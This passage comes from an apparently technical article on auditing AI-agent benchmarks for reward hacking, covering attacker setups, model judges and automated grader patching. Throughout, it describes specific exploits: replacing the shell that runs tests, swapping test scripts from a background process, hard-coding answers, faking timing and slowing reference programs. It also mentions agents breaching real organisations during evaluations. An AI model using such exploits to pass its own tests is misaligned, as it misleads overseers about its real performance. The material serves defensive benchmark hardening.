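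A capable model can be a poor attacker because it may solve the task honestly even when told to cheat. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, released 6,289 attack runs by three models told to pass without solving the task as intended. Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of its 2,146 passing runs, compared with 151 of 1,169 for GPT-5.4 and 38 of 1,533 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have been more reluctant to cheat, or it may have found the honest solution easier. Either way, an auditor learns little from the legitimate runs about whether the grader has a weakness.

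Using several models reduces this problem. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also tell the attacker to stop and say so if it finds no shortcut, instead of completing the task normally.

Auditors could instead give agents the ordinary instructions and watch for cheating. This shows what agents do unprompted, but it can take many runs to expose a rare shortcut. Rajan's one-shot attacks found 9 hackable tasks among the 112 in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Of 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, a language model judged only 12 to be wrong. The first figure counts tasks and the second counts patches, which can also be wrong through honest mistakes, but together they suggest that an auditor who only watched would need many runs.

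Examining runs can still reveal exploits that nobody asked for. Rajan examined runs that had passed their tests and later served as training data for a coding agent. In one, the submitted patch detected the tests by the random numbers they used, then returned answers from a table the agent had hard-coded.

A designer who wants to find shortcuts before release should therefore tell agents to look for them. Watching agents attempt the tasks normally is more useful after release, for estimating how much shortcuts have affected real scores.

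### What the attacker may see

A blind attacker sees only what a tested agent would see. A grader-aware attacker may also read the grader's code but can't change it.

Zhong and colleagues give an example from KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program, so slowing the reference program also raises the score. One grader-aware attacker made the reference program do pointless work before each timed run, and the grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 blind attempts at the same task used this trick, although an agent could in principle think of it without seeing any code.

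Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They added a third condition, in which a blind attacker received descriptions of eight exploits published by other researchers. The table shows the share of tasks that each model hacked at least once in three attempts against the original graders.

| Model | Blind | Blind with published exploits | Grader-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
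| Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 46.1% | 95.1% |

The 102 tasks are ones that a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could both solve and hack, so these percentages don't estimate the rates for Terminal-Bench as a whole. The comparison across each row is still informative. Gemini hacked less than half as many tasks as Opus 5 without the code, but about the same number with it.

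Access to the code can thus make up for much of an attacker's weakness. This is a good reason to give current attackers the code when a benchmark has to withstand future models, as Zhong and colleagues also argue. But the success rate of an attacker that knows how the grader works is a poor predictor of cheating in scored runs.

### Attempts and feedback

More attempts find more shortcuts, but with diminishing returns. In the blind condition above, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of individual attempts. If every attempt on every task had an independent 43.5% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed on 1 − 0.565³, or 82%, of the tasks. In fact, at least one succeeded on only 68.6%, because the successes clustered on the easier tasks.

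The tasks an attacker hacks also vary between runs. Sonnet 5.5 hacked at most 29 of Rajan's 49 tasks in any one run, but hacked 35 at least once over the three runs. An auditor should therefore report the number of attempts and say whether a percentage is of attempts or of tasks.

Attackers can also learn from earlier failures. Zhong and colleagues allow up to three attempts in each round and show the second and third attackers transcripts of the earlier failures so that they don't repeat the same approaches. Zeng and colleagues provide a summary of each failed attempt along with the grader's output. This makes sense for finding as many shortcuts as possible, but an agent being tested has no such record. To measure how well a grader resists attack, Zeng and colleagues use agents that know nothing about earlier attempts.

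An adversarial audit needs strict isolation because it asks a capable agent to get around restrictions, and the benchmark's own boundary may fail too. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, as METR reported that August, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Four audits compared

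Published audits have combined these settings in very different ways.

| Audit | Attacker | Can it read the grader? | Attempts | How the auditors confirm a hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra | Probably not | Not reported | The real grader awards credit; any further check is not reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | One exploit agent | Not reported | One | People read the transcript |
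| BenchJack | A coding agent | Yes | Repeated refinement of one exploit | The exploit runs through the benchmark's official program |
| Blind audit of terminal tasks | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | No | About 21 per task in the first stage | A model judge, with some checks by hand |

Spence and colleagues ran their audits of SRE-Bench through the same pipeline they use for scored runs. That pipeline removes the grader's code from the agent's container, so the attackers probably couldn't see it, although the team doesn't confirm this. Reusing the pipeline is valuable because it gives the attacker exactly the files a tested agent will receive. The leaked name was harmless in the source code and became a leak only when it survived into the binary, so an auditor who read only the source could easily have missed it.

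Zhong and colleagues report that when the Terminal-Bench 2.0 maintainers audited a task, they had an exploit agent attempt it once, and people then read the transcript. People can catch odd behaviour that an automatic check would miss, and reading one transcript per task is manageable for 89 tasks. But if an attacker would find a shortcut in one attempt out of ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing it, compared with 11% for 21 independent attempts. Zeng and colleagues report that the official Terminal-Bench repository has since adopted an early version of their automated exploit-finding procedure.

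BenchJack, by Wang and colleagues, attacks the benchmark as a whole instead of going through its tasks one by one. It directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. **Mapping the grader.** The agent installs the benchmark, finds the code that runs and scores it, and notes every place where the grader handles something a tested agent controls. It also records the identifier of every task.
2. **Scanning for flaws.** The agent compares this map with the eight classes of fault described in the previous section and inspects individual tasks. It lists each flaw with its location, an explanation and a severity. Ordinary search tools help with simple faults, such as a grader that executes submitted text, but they tend to miss errors of logic.
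3. **Building an exploit.** The agent writes a program that gets the highest score it can without solving any task. It tests the program and improves it until it works on as many tasks as possible.

The third stage matters because a score is much easier to check than a list of suspected flaws. Wang and colleagues count an exploit only if it starts the benchmark in the official way and uses a default or minimal agent. BenchJack can read everything while it searches for an exploit, but the finished exploit can't depend on anything a tested agent wouldn't have.

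Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. BenchJack built a working exploit for every benchmark, and the exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. These results show that an agent being tested could carry out the exploits, but not how likely it is to think of them.

The blind audit comes closer to that question, though its attackers still had instructions to cheat. It covered five collections of terminal tasks. Bercovich and colleagues describe how it worked:

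1. Several models attacked the tasks under various prompts, making more than 40,000 attempts in total.
2. A language model sorted the runs into serious exploits, less serious hacks, legitimate solutions and runs that earned no credit.
3. The team selected the 395 tasks with at least one hack and attacked them again, more thoroughly.
4. After automatic classification and some checks by hand, the team confirmed 331 tasks as hackable.

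Zhong and colleagues, who include all six members of that team, later gave the number as 323. The published dataset, also called Terminal Wrench, holds 3,632 runs that the team classed as hacks. Most were crude. In 2,243, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but contained no real logic, and in 1,071 it made up the expected output. The agent replaced or altered system programs, as with the fake `xrandr`, in only 428. A run can count in more than one of these categories.

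An audit like BenchJack is therefore better for checking whether the scoring system is secure, because it can expose a flaw that affects every task at once. The blind audit is better at finding weak checks in individual tasks. After either audit, designers still need to attack the final files under the real conditions, as Spence and colleagues did.

### Why Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 13 hackable tasks, or 47, or nearly 89

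Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how far apart published counts can be. Three papers with overlapping teams report on what seems to be the same blind audit:

| Paper | Hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Hackable tasks in all five collections |
|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues (April 2026) | 14 of 89 | 331 of 1,860 |
| Zhong and colleagues (June 2026) | 13 of 89 | 323 of 1,968 |
| Zeng and colleagues (October 2026) | 47 of 89 | 409 of 1,860 |

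The two totals in the right-hand column differ because some tasks appear in more than one collection. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original Terminal-Bench, and another collection shares 20 with it. Counting those 108 tasks twice raises the total from 1,860 to 1,968. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from their 323 hackable tasks but not from the total, so their 16% is slightly low, and the rate without duplicates is 17.4%.

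The jump from 13 to 47 is much harder to explain, and Zeng and colleagues give no reason for it. They list the same three attacking models, 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks as the earlier papers. They report the same number of hackable tasks, 238, in SETA, the largest of the five collections. The entire increase is in the other four collections, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 to 171.

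Duplicates can't explain the difference, because Bercovich and colleagues counted only 348 hackable tasks even with every duplicate included. If the later paper had dropped the second stage and accepted every candidate from the first, the count would still have been only 395. The team may have added tasks or accepted some it had previously rejected, but then the number of hacks should have changed too. One of the figures may be a mistake.

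For those three attackers, 13 or 14 is the better-supported count until the team explains the difference, because Bercovich and colleagues break it down by collection and have released the runs behind it. That count is probably too low for current models, since Opus 5, working blind, hacked nearly nine in ten of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Zeng and colleagues selected.

BenchJack's exploits probably work on nearly all 89 tasks, given the near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. Part of the gap exists because an agent that has read the grader can replace the program that starts the tests, while a blind agent has to guess which program that is.

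The two audits also count different kinds of exploits. Bercovich and colleagues describe the exploits in their dataset as specific to each task. BenchJack looks for one exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, which succeeds on Terminal-Bench because its graders are similar enough. Four of the eight published exploits in Zeng and colleagues' experiment came from an earlier disclosure by members of the BenchJack team, and all four replace or intercept the software that runs the tests. Given descriptions of all eight, Opus 5 hacked all 102 tasks.

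The low count mostly reflects tasks whose own checks are weak, while the high count reflects a weakness the tasks share. The shared weakness is more alarming but may be easier to fix, because one change to the common set-up could protect every task.

These counts describe an old version. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). The version 4.0 notes list fixes to another 19 tasks and the removal of tasks that had become too easy. Rajan's one-shot attacks found only 2 of 62 tasks hackable in version 4.1. That is encouraging, but a one-shot attack is a much weaker test than 21 attempts per task, and the rate can't be compared directly with 13 of 89.

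### Sorting hacks from honest solutions

An attacker can pass without cheating, so every audit needs a way to classify its passing runs. The blind audit used a language model, which classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks.

The 4,848 runs all come from tasks that the team had already confirmed as hackable, and in every run the agent had been told to cheat. That percentage therefore does not imply that three quarters of passing runs on these benchmarks are hacks.

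Zeng and colleagues reproduce the judge's instructions, which define a hack as earning credit through a shortcut or exploit that targets the grader instead of completing the task as intended. Examples include copying answers from leaked test data and writing a hollow program that satisfies only the visible checks. The judge sees the transcript, the score and the grader's output. If the transcript is too long, the software cuts the end, so the judge could miss an exploit that came late in the run.

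Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge. In one task, the agent had to find out which network addresses an application contacts by capturing its traffic. It read the addresses in the application's source code instead, and the grader accepted them because it checked only the final report. Zeng and colleagues list this as a failure of the grader. The case resembles the leaked name in SRE-Bench, where the agent also reached a correct answer from a file it could read. But there is a stronger argument against the agent here, because the task specified the method.

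The number of hacks also depends on what the auditor counts as a hack. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) quotes the dataset's description, which says the folder of hacks contains both serious and less serious exploits. The figure of 3,632 therefore includes both.

#### How reliable are model judges?

Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments where the judge had found a hack, and they found no false positives. This is good evidence that most of the 323 tasks are hackable, but it doesn't prove that all of them are. Even if the 49 had been a random sample, finding no false positives would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% (at 95% confidence), or around 19 of the 323 tasks.

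The check also provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on individual runs, because one real hack is enough to make an environment hackable even if the judge misclassified other runs. And it would miss a subtle hack that the judge mistook for an honest solution, because it covered only the environments the judge had flagged.

Bercovich and colleagues tested how much a judge depends on the agent's written reasoning. They had GPT-5.4 give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and compared the hacks with 2,352 honest runs. They repeated the test after rewriting the reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and again after deleting all the agent's commentary and leaving only its actions and their results.

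| What the judge sees | AUC | Hacks caught when 5% of honest runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.97 | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column is more relevant to an auditor than the AUC, even when the AUC is as high as 0.92. If 100 of 1,000 passing runs were hacks, a judge given only the actions would catch 44 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest runs, so about half the runs it flagged would be honest.

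The result for full transcripts is probably too favourable. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* notes that the attackers had instructions to cheat and often mentioned them in their reasoning, while the agents in the honest runs had no such instructions. An agent that cheats on its own initiative may be less open about it. A language model also helped decide which runs were hacks, so the test partly measures whether one model agrees with another.

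Models can disagree a lot on difficult cases. Rajan ran 873 passing patches from the training data mentioned earlier and found 169 that behaved differently from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. One model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, judged 88 wrong, including 56 of those 60. No person labelled any of these patches, so we can't independently tell which model was more accurate.

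#### Comparing a patch with the official fix

For bug fixes, auditors can run the code instead of relying entirely on a judge's opinion. Rajan first compares the text of a passing patch with the official fix, ignoring differences such as spacing and comments. If they don't match, a language model writes a short program that tries both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. The program runs twice on the official fix so that Rajan can discard any input whose result varies by chance. A patch counts as an exploit if its result differs from the official fix's on any remaining input.

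When Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 no part of the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) turned out to be the official fix. The model had described one of them as a "minimal true fix". When Rajan showed it the start of the fix and told it to produce something else, this happened in only 6 of 141 cases. The shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the right one, so an audit that counts every passing attack will overcount hackable tasks. If Rajan had not compared the exploits with the official fixes, Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%.

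The comparison can also overstate the number of wrong patches, because a patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Two good programmers might handle an unusual input differently if the bug report doesn't mention it. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, Sonnet 5.5's average fell from 57.8% of tasks to 21.8%. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how often the tests accept a clearly wrong fix, although checking only a handful of inputs will miss some faults.

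Some of the exploits were unmistakable. One patch checked which function had called it and behaved differently when called from two of the test functions. Another applied the correct settings only when the file names exactly matched those in the test.

This method needs a reference solution and a result that a program can compare. It suits bug fixes but would be harder to apply to a task such as configuring a server, where two correct solutions may have little in common. It would also have missed the leaked name in SRE-Bench, which left no trace in the agent's submission.

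#### Hidden tests and altered files

Two simpler methods don't need a judge to read the transcript. Auditors can run tests the agent never saw, which should expose a program that has memorised the answers to the visible ones. They can also check whether the agent altered the test files.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared both methods with a model judge and with human review. It used programming problems from an existing benchmark, in an environment where agents could easily store the expected answers in their code or edit the tests. The judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection very little.

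That result may not carry over to harder tasks, because the agents in *EvilGenie* could cheat in obvious ways, which a judge is most likely to recognise. Failing hidden tests is poor evidence of cheating on its own, since an honest program with a bug can fail them too. File checks take little effort and rarely need interpretation, but they miss an agent that stores answers in its own program without touching the test files.

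Neither method would have detected the leaked name. A person or a model had to read the transcript to see how the agent had found the trigger.

#### Tasks where passing proves cheating

Auditors can avoid most of these judgements by making a task impossible to complete honestly. Zeng and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench, which changes programming tasks so that the written instructions conflict with the tests. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any pass means the agent disregarded the instructions.

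Altering tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions gives a clean measure of how readily an agent exploits tests, though a pass arguably isn't always dishonest. A programmer who notices the contradiction may reasonably conclude that the instructions are wrong. The method also measures the agent more than the benchmark, because the altered tasks aren't the ones that produce the published scores.

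*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* keeps the original tasks solvable and plants two kinds of shortcut in them, a hidden copy of the solution and a chance to read the tests. Because the designers know where the shortcuts are, they can record automatically whether an agent uses them. They built on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they expected to contain fewer unknown shortcuts than version 2.0. But their software detects only the shortcuts they planted, so it would miss an agent that ignored both and replaced a system program instead.

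## Patching shortcuts without rejecting honest solutions

Once an audit confirms an exploit, the designers have to change the benchmark so that the exploit fails and honest solutions still pass. It is easy to achieve only one of these. In one published case, an automated patching system built a grader that couldn't be hacked because it rejected every submission.

Unpatched graders also reject correct work, as OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong solutions, but they seem to have misread it. Any check that a patch adds could also reject correct work, so designers should prefer repairs that add no checks when they can.

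### Matching the patch to the shortcut

| Patch | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the leaked answer | Honest agents don't need it | The agent can get the same answer elsewhere |
| Generate secrets afresh for each run | An agent could record an answer and reuse it | Something that stays the same still reveals the answer |
| Check for collateral damage | An agent can pass by wrecking something the grader ignores | The grader rejects honest work done in an unexpected way |
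| Move the grader out of the agent's reach | The agent can alter the grader or its output | The grader still trusts what the agent sends it |
| Redesign the task | No check can separate honest work from the exploit | New scores aren't comparable with old ones |

Deleting a leaked answer is the safest repair for honest agents. WebArena's task files contained the expected answers, and an agent could open those files in its browser. One of BenchJack's patches moved the answers into separate files and stopped the browser from opening local files. The SRE-Bench team made the same kind of repair when it removed the leaked name.

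Fresh secrets stop an agent from reusing an answer only if everything that could reveal the answer also changes. MLE-bench makes its hidden test sets by splitting public data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The split used to be the same every time, so BenchJack's exploit downloaded the data, repeated the split and copied the answers for 74 of 75 competitions. The patched version splits the data differently each time but keeps the original row identifiers. A new exploit looked these up in the Kaggle data and again copied the answers for 74 competitions.

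A check for collateral damage defeats exploits such as the SRE-Bench cleanup tool that deletes everything. It is also the patch most likely to penalize honest agents, because the designers must decide in advance what a good solution would leave unchanged. Checks on the result are usually safer than checks on the method. For example, SWE-Bench Pro's patched grader fails a run if the log lists a required test as failed, even if the log also lists it as passed. This catches an agent that prints a false pass after a real failure, and honest agents rarely produce a log with both results.

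Moving the grader takes more work, but then the designers don't have to guess how an agent will attack. A redesign takes the most work and is sometimes the only option.

### The attacker–fixer–solver loop

Zhong and colleagues automated the search for patches with three agents, each working in its own container. An attacker looks for exploits, a fixer patches them, and a solver does the task honestly. Before the loop begins, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the system excludes the task if they all fail. Each round then has four steps:

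1. **Attack.** The attacker gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the work. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against that attacker.
2. **Patch.** The fixer receives the successful exploit and the grader's code. It can edit the tests and the files that build the agent's environment, but not the instruction or the reference solution.
3. **Validate.** The solver makes one honest attempt at the patched task.
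4. **Commit or revert.** If the solver passes, the patch becomes part of the task. Otherwise the system discards the patch, and the fixer tries again on the same exploit with a log of the solver's failure.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds. By default, the attacker can read the grader's code in the first eight rounds but must work without it in the last two. Its instructions forbid using anything an agent would have almost no chance of finding without the code, such as the name of an internal variable. This rule is sensible because each patch may make the grader reject some honest solutions, and that risk is hardly worth taking to block an attack that agents are so unlikely to find.

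The fixer can also decide that the attacker solved the task honestly and leave the grader unchanged. If it decides this three times in a row, the task counts as robust. A fixer that repeatedly mistakes an exploit for honest work will therefore leave the shortcut in place.

One honest attempt is a weak test of a patch. If a patch breaks a method that one in five honest solutions uses, it still has a four-in-five chance of passing, because the solver will probably use a different method. A harmless patch can also fail validation by chance, which will happen three times in ten if the solver passes only 70% of its honest attempts at the task.

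False rejections also add up across patches. If ten patches each independently reject 2% of honest solutions, together they reject about 18%. Testing a patch on one honest solution would have only a 2% chance of exposing the problem.

### Sharing fixes between tasks

Every KernelBench task uses the same grading code, so one exploit can work on all of them. The grader measures speed with an ordinary Python timing function. If an agent replaces that function with one that always returns zero, the grader reports an infinite speed-up. Fixers working on separate tasks would each have to write the same patch.

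Zhong and colleagues avoid this by giving the fixers a shared pool, a git repository that starts as a copy of one task's grader. Each fixer adds general repairs to the pool but leaves out those specific to its own task. When the pool has new repairs, the next round of each task skips the attack. Instead, the fixer merges the repairs into the task's grader, and the solver validates the result as usual.

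A task can't skip the attack twice in a row, since otherwise it could keep importing repairs without being attacked. Each round starts only after all tasks have finished the previous one, so that they all start with the same pool.

In the KernelBench experiment, fixers working on 45 tasks added 171 changes to the pool. Zhong and colleagues examined the final grader for one task, square matrix multiplication, and found that it retained 15 of those changes, all written by fixers working on 13 other tasks. These included running the reference program and the agent's program in separate processes, and choosing test data that an agent can't predict.

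The pool saves a lot of duplicated work, but a bad repair spreads in the same way as a good one.

### KernelBench before and after

The attacker and fixer in these experiments were both Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak Google model. Zhong and colleagues then tested the matrix task's grader with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7, neither of which could see the grader's code. The models had to find an exploit themselves in the unhinted attacks, but received a description of one of 15 published exploits in the hinted ones.

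An attack succeeded if the grader reported at least a 12-fold speed-up. An honest solution passed if it was correct and at least half as fast as the reference program. The last three rows of the table come from versions of the loop in which the attacker worked blind, the tasks didn't share a pool, or both.

| Grader | Gemini: unhinted | Gemini: hinted | Gemini: honest | Opus: unhinted | Opus: hinted | Opus: honest |
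|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 62% | 98% | 61% | 44% | 90% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, with two defences relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Blind attacker, no pool | 20% | 52% | 98% | 61% | 44% | 90% |
| Blind attacker, with pool | 0% | 6% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 90% |
| Grader-aware attacker, no pool | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

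The third row is the main result, and it is impressive because the loop ran on a weaker model than either attacker. When the attacker worked blind and the tasks shared no pool, the loop stopped after two rounds. Its patches cut Gemini's unhinted success from 76% to 20% but had no effect on Opus, possibly because Gemini 3 Flash attacks in much the same way as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the patches suited Pro better.

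Zhong and colleagues conclude that grader access and the pool both contribute. The pool clearly helped when the attacker was blind. With grader access, though, the version without a pool was already within two percentage points of a perfect defence. It isn't clear whether the team relaxed any defences in that version, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the pool was worth having for this task.

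The zeros also come from one task, matrix multiplication. Testing one task is reasonable for most of the exploits, because the tasks share a grader, but four of the 15 published exploits depend on the mathematics of particular tasks. In one of them, the agent skips a calculation because it can predict the average result. Matrix multiplication doesn't allow that shortcut, so the 0% is little evidence that the patched grader would stop these four exploits on tasks where they apply.

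Another limit is that the team collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader. The team argues that a blind attacker would have submitted the same thing each time, since it never sees the grader or its verdict. That seems right, but the test doesn't show what an attacker could do after reading the patched code. The loop's own grader-aware attacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

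### How the grader came to reject every honest solution

The second row of the KernelBench table shows the loop's output before anyone corrected it. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution from both models.

This happened because Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver agent with a stored reference solution during validation to reduce computing. Most agents submit custom GPU code with `load_inline`, a standard function in PyTorch, the library the tasks use. The task instructions also show this method. The reference solution never calls `load_inline`, so a patch could break the function and still pass validation.

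The fixers broke `load_inline` while trying to block a real exploit. A Python program can inspect the chain of functions that called it, and a dishonest submission could use this to look inside the grader. The fixers disabled the inspection tools, but `load_inline` needs them to find the file it has to compile.

A second defence was also too strict. Some exploits hand the real work to a background process so that the timer misses it. To prevent this, the fixers ran each timed trial in a new thread, a separate line of execution within a program. But some honest solutions open their own connection to NVIDIA's mathematics library and reuse it in later trials. The connection works only in the thread that opened it, so these solutions crashed in the next trial.

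Opus usually opened its own connection, while Gemini used one that PyTorch provides. The round-11 grader, which had the threading fault but a milder version of the other defence, accepted 94% of Gemini's honest solutions and only 22% of Opus's. The original grader accepted 98% and 90%, respectively. A leaderboard that used the round-11 grader would have placed Gemini far ahead of Opus, largely because of this difference in coding style.

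The milder defence in round 11 came from a fixer that ran a test the loop didn't require. While merging repairs from the pool, it wrote a test solution that used `load_inline`, saw it fail, and narrowed the defence until the solution worked. Over the next two rounds, the stricter version from the pool replaced this correct repair again, because fixers on other tasks hadn't run the same test.

Zhong and colleagues fixed the final grader after the loop ended. They showed Gemini 3 Flash an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The model relaxed both defences in one attempt. The honest pass rates rose to 98% and 92%, and none of the saved attacks succeeded. On KernelBench, the grader both stopped the attacks and preserved the honest pass rate only after this extra step, although Zhong and colleagues credit the loop with both in their summary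 of the results.

Spence and colleagues require each of SRE-Bench's reference solutions to still score 6/6 after a patch. This regression check can't detect a patch that rejects honest methods the reference solutions don't use.

How much this matters depends on the domain. The file-format grader only compares the recovered files, so how a decoder works doesn't affect the grade. Cleaning up after malware leaves more room for judgement, and someone who knows the strict grading rules would probably never break them when writing a reference solution.

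After each patch, the designers could run a better check by retesting a collection of honest solutions from different models and, if possible, people, and investigating any that stopped passing. Retesting the 49 honest Gemini submissions that Zhong and colleagues used for their evaluation would have exposed the `load_inline` fault as soon as it appeared. This check is easy when a submission is a single file, but harder when the agent changes a whole system, because the designers have to save and replay those changes.

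### What 77 terminal tasks gained and lost

For Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues used a real solver agent, again Gemini 3 Flash. They began with 100 tasks and removed the 23 that the solver couldn't complete, so the results apply to tasks that a fairly weak model can solve.

The patches cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unhinted attacks by more than half, from 39.2% of attempts to 16.7%. Its honest pass rate also fell by about one-seventh, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

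Zhong and colleagues treat the lost passes as honest solutions that the stricter graders wrongly reject. One task asked the agent to debug a logistic regression. An exploit had faked the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer added a test that compares the agent's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped the exploit but also rejected solvers that had changed the formula, for example by adding a common term that keeps the model's coefficients small.

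Some of the lost passes may have been undeserved, though, because a lax grader accepts incomplete work that a stricter one may be right to fail. A model judge flagged only five of the honest agent's passes as illegitimate, but it was looking for cheating, not for honest mistakes. Somebody would have to read the newly rejected solutions to find out how many were correct.

The number of tasks that Gemini solved honestly at least once in three attempts fell from 65 to 57. That drop alone could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). The fall across individual attempts is statistically clearer (*p* = 0.011), but that test overstates the evidence because it treats three attempts at the same task as independent.

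Leaving out the pool or the attacker's access to the grader shows what was lost in exchange for the extra protection. The original figures in this table differ slightly from those above because they combine three sets of runs.

| Grader | Unhinted attacks | Hinted attacks | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Grader-aware attacker, with pool | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |
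| Grader-aware attacker, no pool | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Blind attacker, with pool | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |

The version that stopped the most attacks also rejected more honest solutions than any other. With a blind attacker and a pool, the loop stopped nearly half of the unhinted attacks and lowered the honest pass rate by only about two percentage points. This version may be better for a benchmark meant mainly to compare honest agents. It would be a poor choice if agents might know the published exploits, because hinted attacks succeeded at least as often against its patched graders as against the originals.

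The attack success rate was slightly higher with the patches, at 56.2% compared with 51.6% without them. That difference could be chance, but it is larger when a model judge removes the attacks that solved the task honestly, with the rate rising from 42.9% to 50.7% (*p* = 0.002). Zhong and colleagues suggest that the patches added new shell commands to the graders, and that the exploits could hijack those commands too.

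Even the best-protected version was weak against hinted attacks. At least one of the eight published exploits still worked on 92.2% of the tasks, down from 100%. The most successful exploit leaves a program running in the background that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with one that awards a pass. Its success rate fell only from 87.3% to 72.9%. All eight exploits rely on the tests running in the container the agent has just used, and none of the patches changed that.

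### BenchJack's patches and the audits that broke them

Wang and colleagues did a similar experiment on ten benchmarks, using the coding agent Claude Code to write the patches. They first replayed the original exploits, and nearly all failed. They then had BenchJack audit the patched benchmarks from scratch, so it could read the new code and look for a way around it.

| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before | Tasks hacked after patching | A new way in |
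|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 | Replace system programs that the checks use |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | Write a perfect score before the new defences start |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 | Look up row identifiers in the public data |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 | Alter a library function that the grader also uses |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 | Wait a few times, then call the task impossible |
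| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 | Pad fake programs until the clean-up ignores them |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 | Put the `conftest.py` file in a subfolder |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | Hide the code in an ordinary project file |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 | Replace the shell that starts the tests |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 | List many possible answers at once |

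(The team counts 241 Terminal-Bench tasks here but gives the benchmark's size as 89 elsewhere, without explaining the difference.)

In the fresh audit, the number of hacked tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-Bench Pro and WebArena. A designer who replayed only the old exploits would have thought that almost every patch worked.

Several patches failed because they blocked a particular exploit instead of fixing the weakness behind it. The patch for SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use prepared instructions and tools, deleted suspicious programs smaller than 4 kilobytes, so the next exploit added about 5 kilobytes of comments to each fake program. OSWorld, a set of desktop-computing tasks, includes some impossible tasks that an agent passes by giving up. Its patch required at least three other actions first, and the new exploit met that requirement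 by waiting before giving up.

An exploit's average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. The new exploit for SWE-Bench Pro worked on 23% of all tasks, but only on Python projects. The team counts 465 tasks from other projects, which leaves 266 Python tasks, so the exploit worked on about 64% of those.

Wang and colleagues then chose the four benchmarks that had responded best to the first patch and ran three rounds of patching and auditing on them. The hack rate fell below 10% on all four and reached 0% on WebArena and OSWorld. This is good evidence that repeated patching can work, but not that three rounds would have been enough for the other six benchmarks, which had responded less well to the first patch.

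The team doesn't report honest pass rates either, and its patching process has no solver. Some of the patches look likely to reject honest work. On OSWorld, one patch gives an automatic zero to any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine, which prevents cheating on those tasks but also makes them impossible to pass honestly. An agent that immediately recognises an impossible task would also fail unless it first performed three pointless actions.

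The SWE-bench Verified patch can also reject honest solutions, because it blocks any submission that changes certain configuration files, including `setup.cfg` and `pyproject.toml`, which a real bug fix may need to edit. Such restrictions can go badly wrong, as they did with KernelBench, so the 0% figures would be more convincing if the team had also tested the patched benchmarks with honest agents.

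### Why faults of design resist patches

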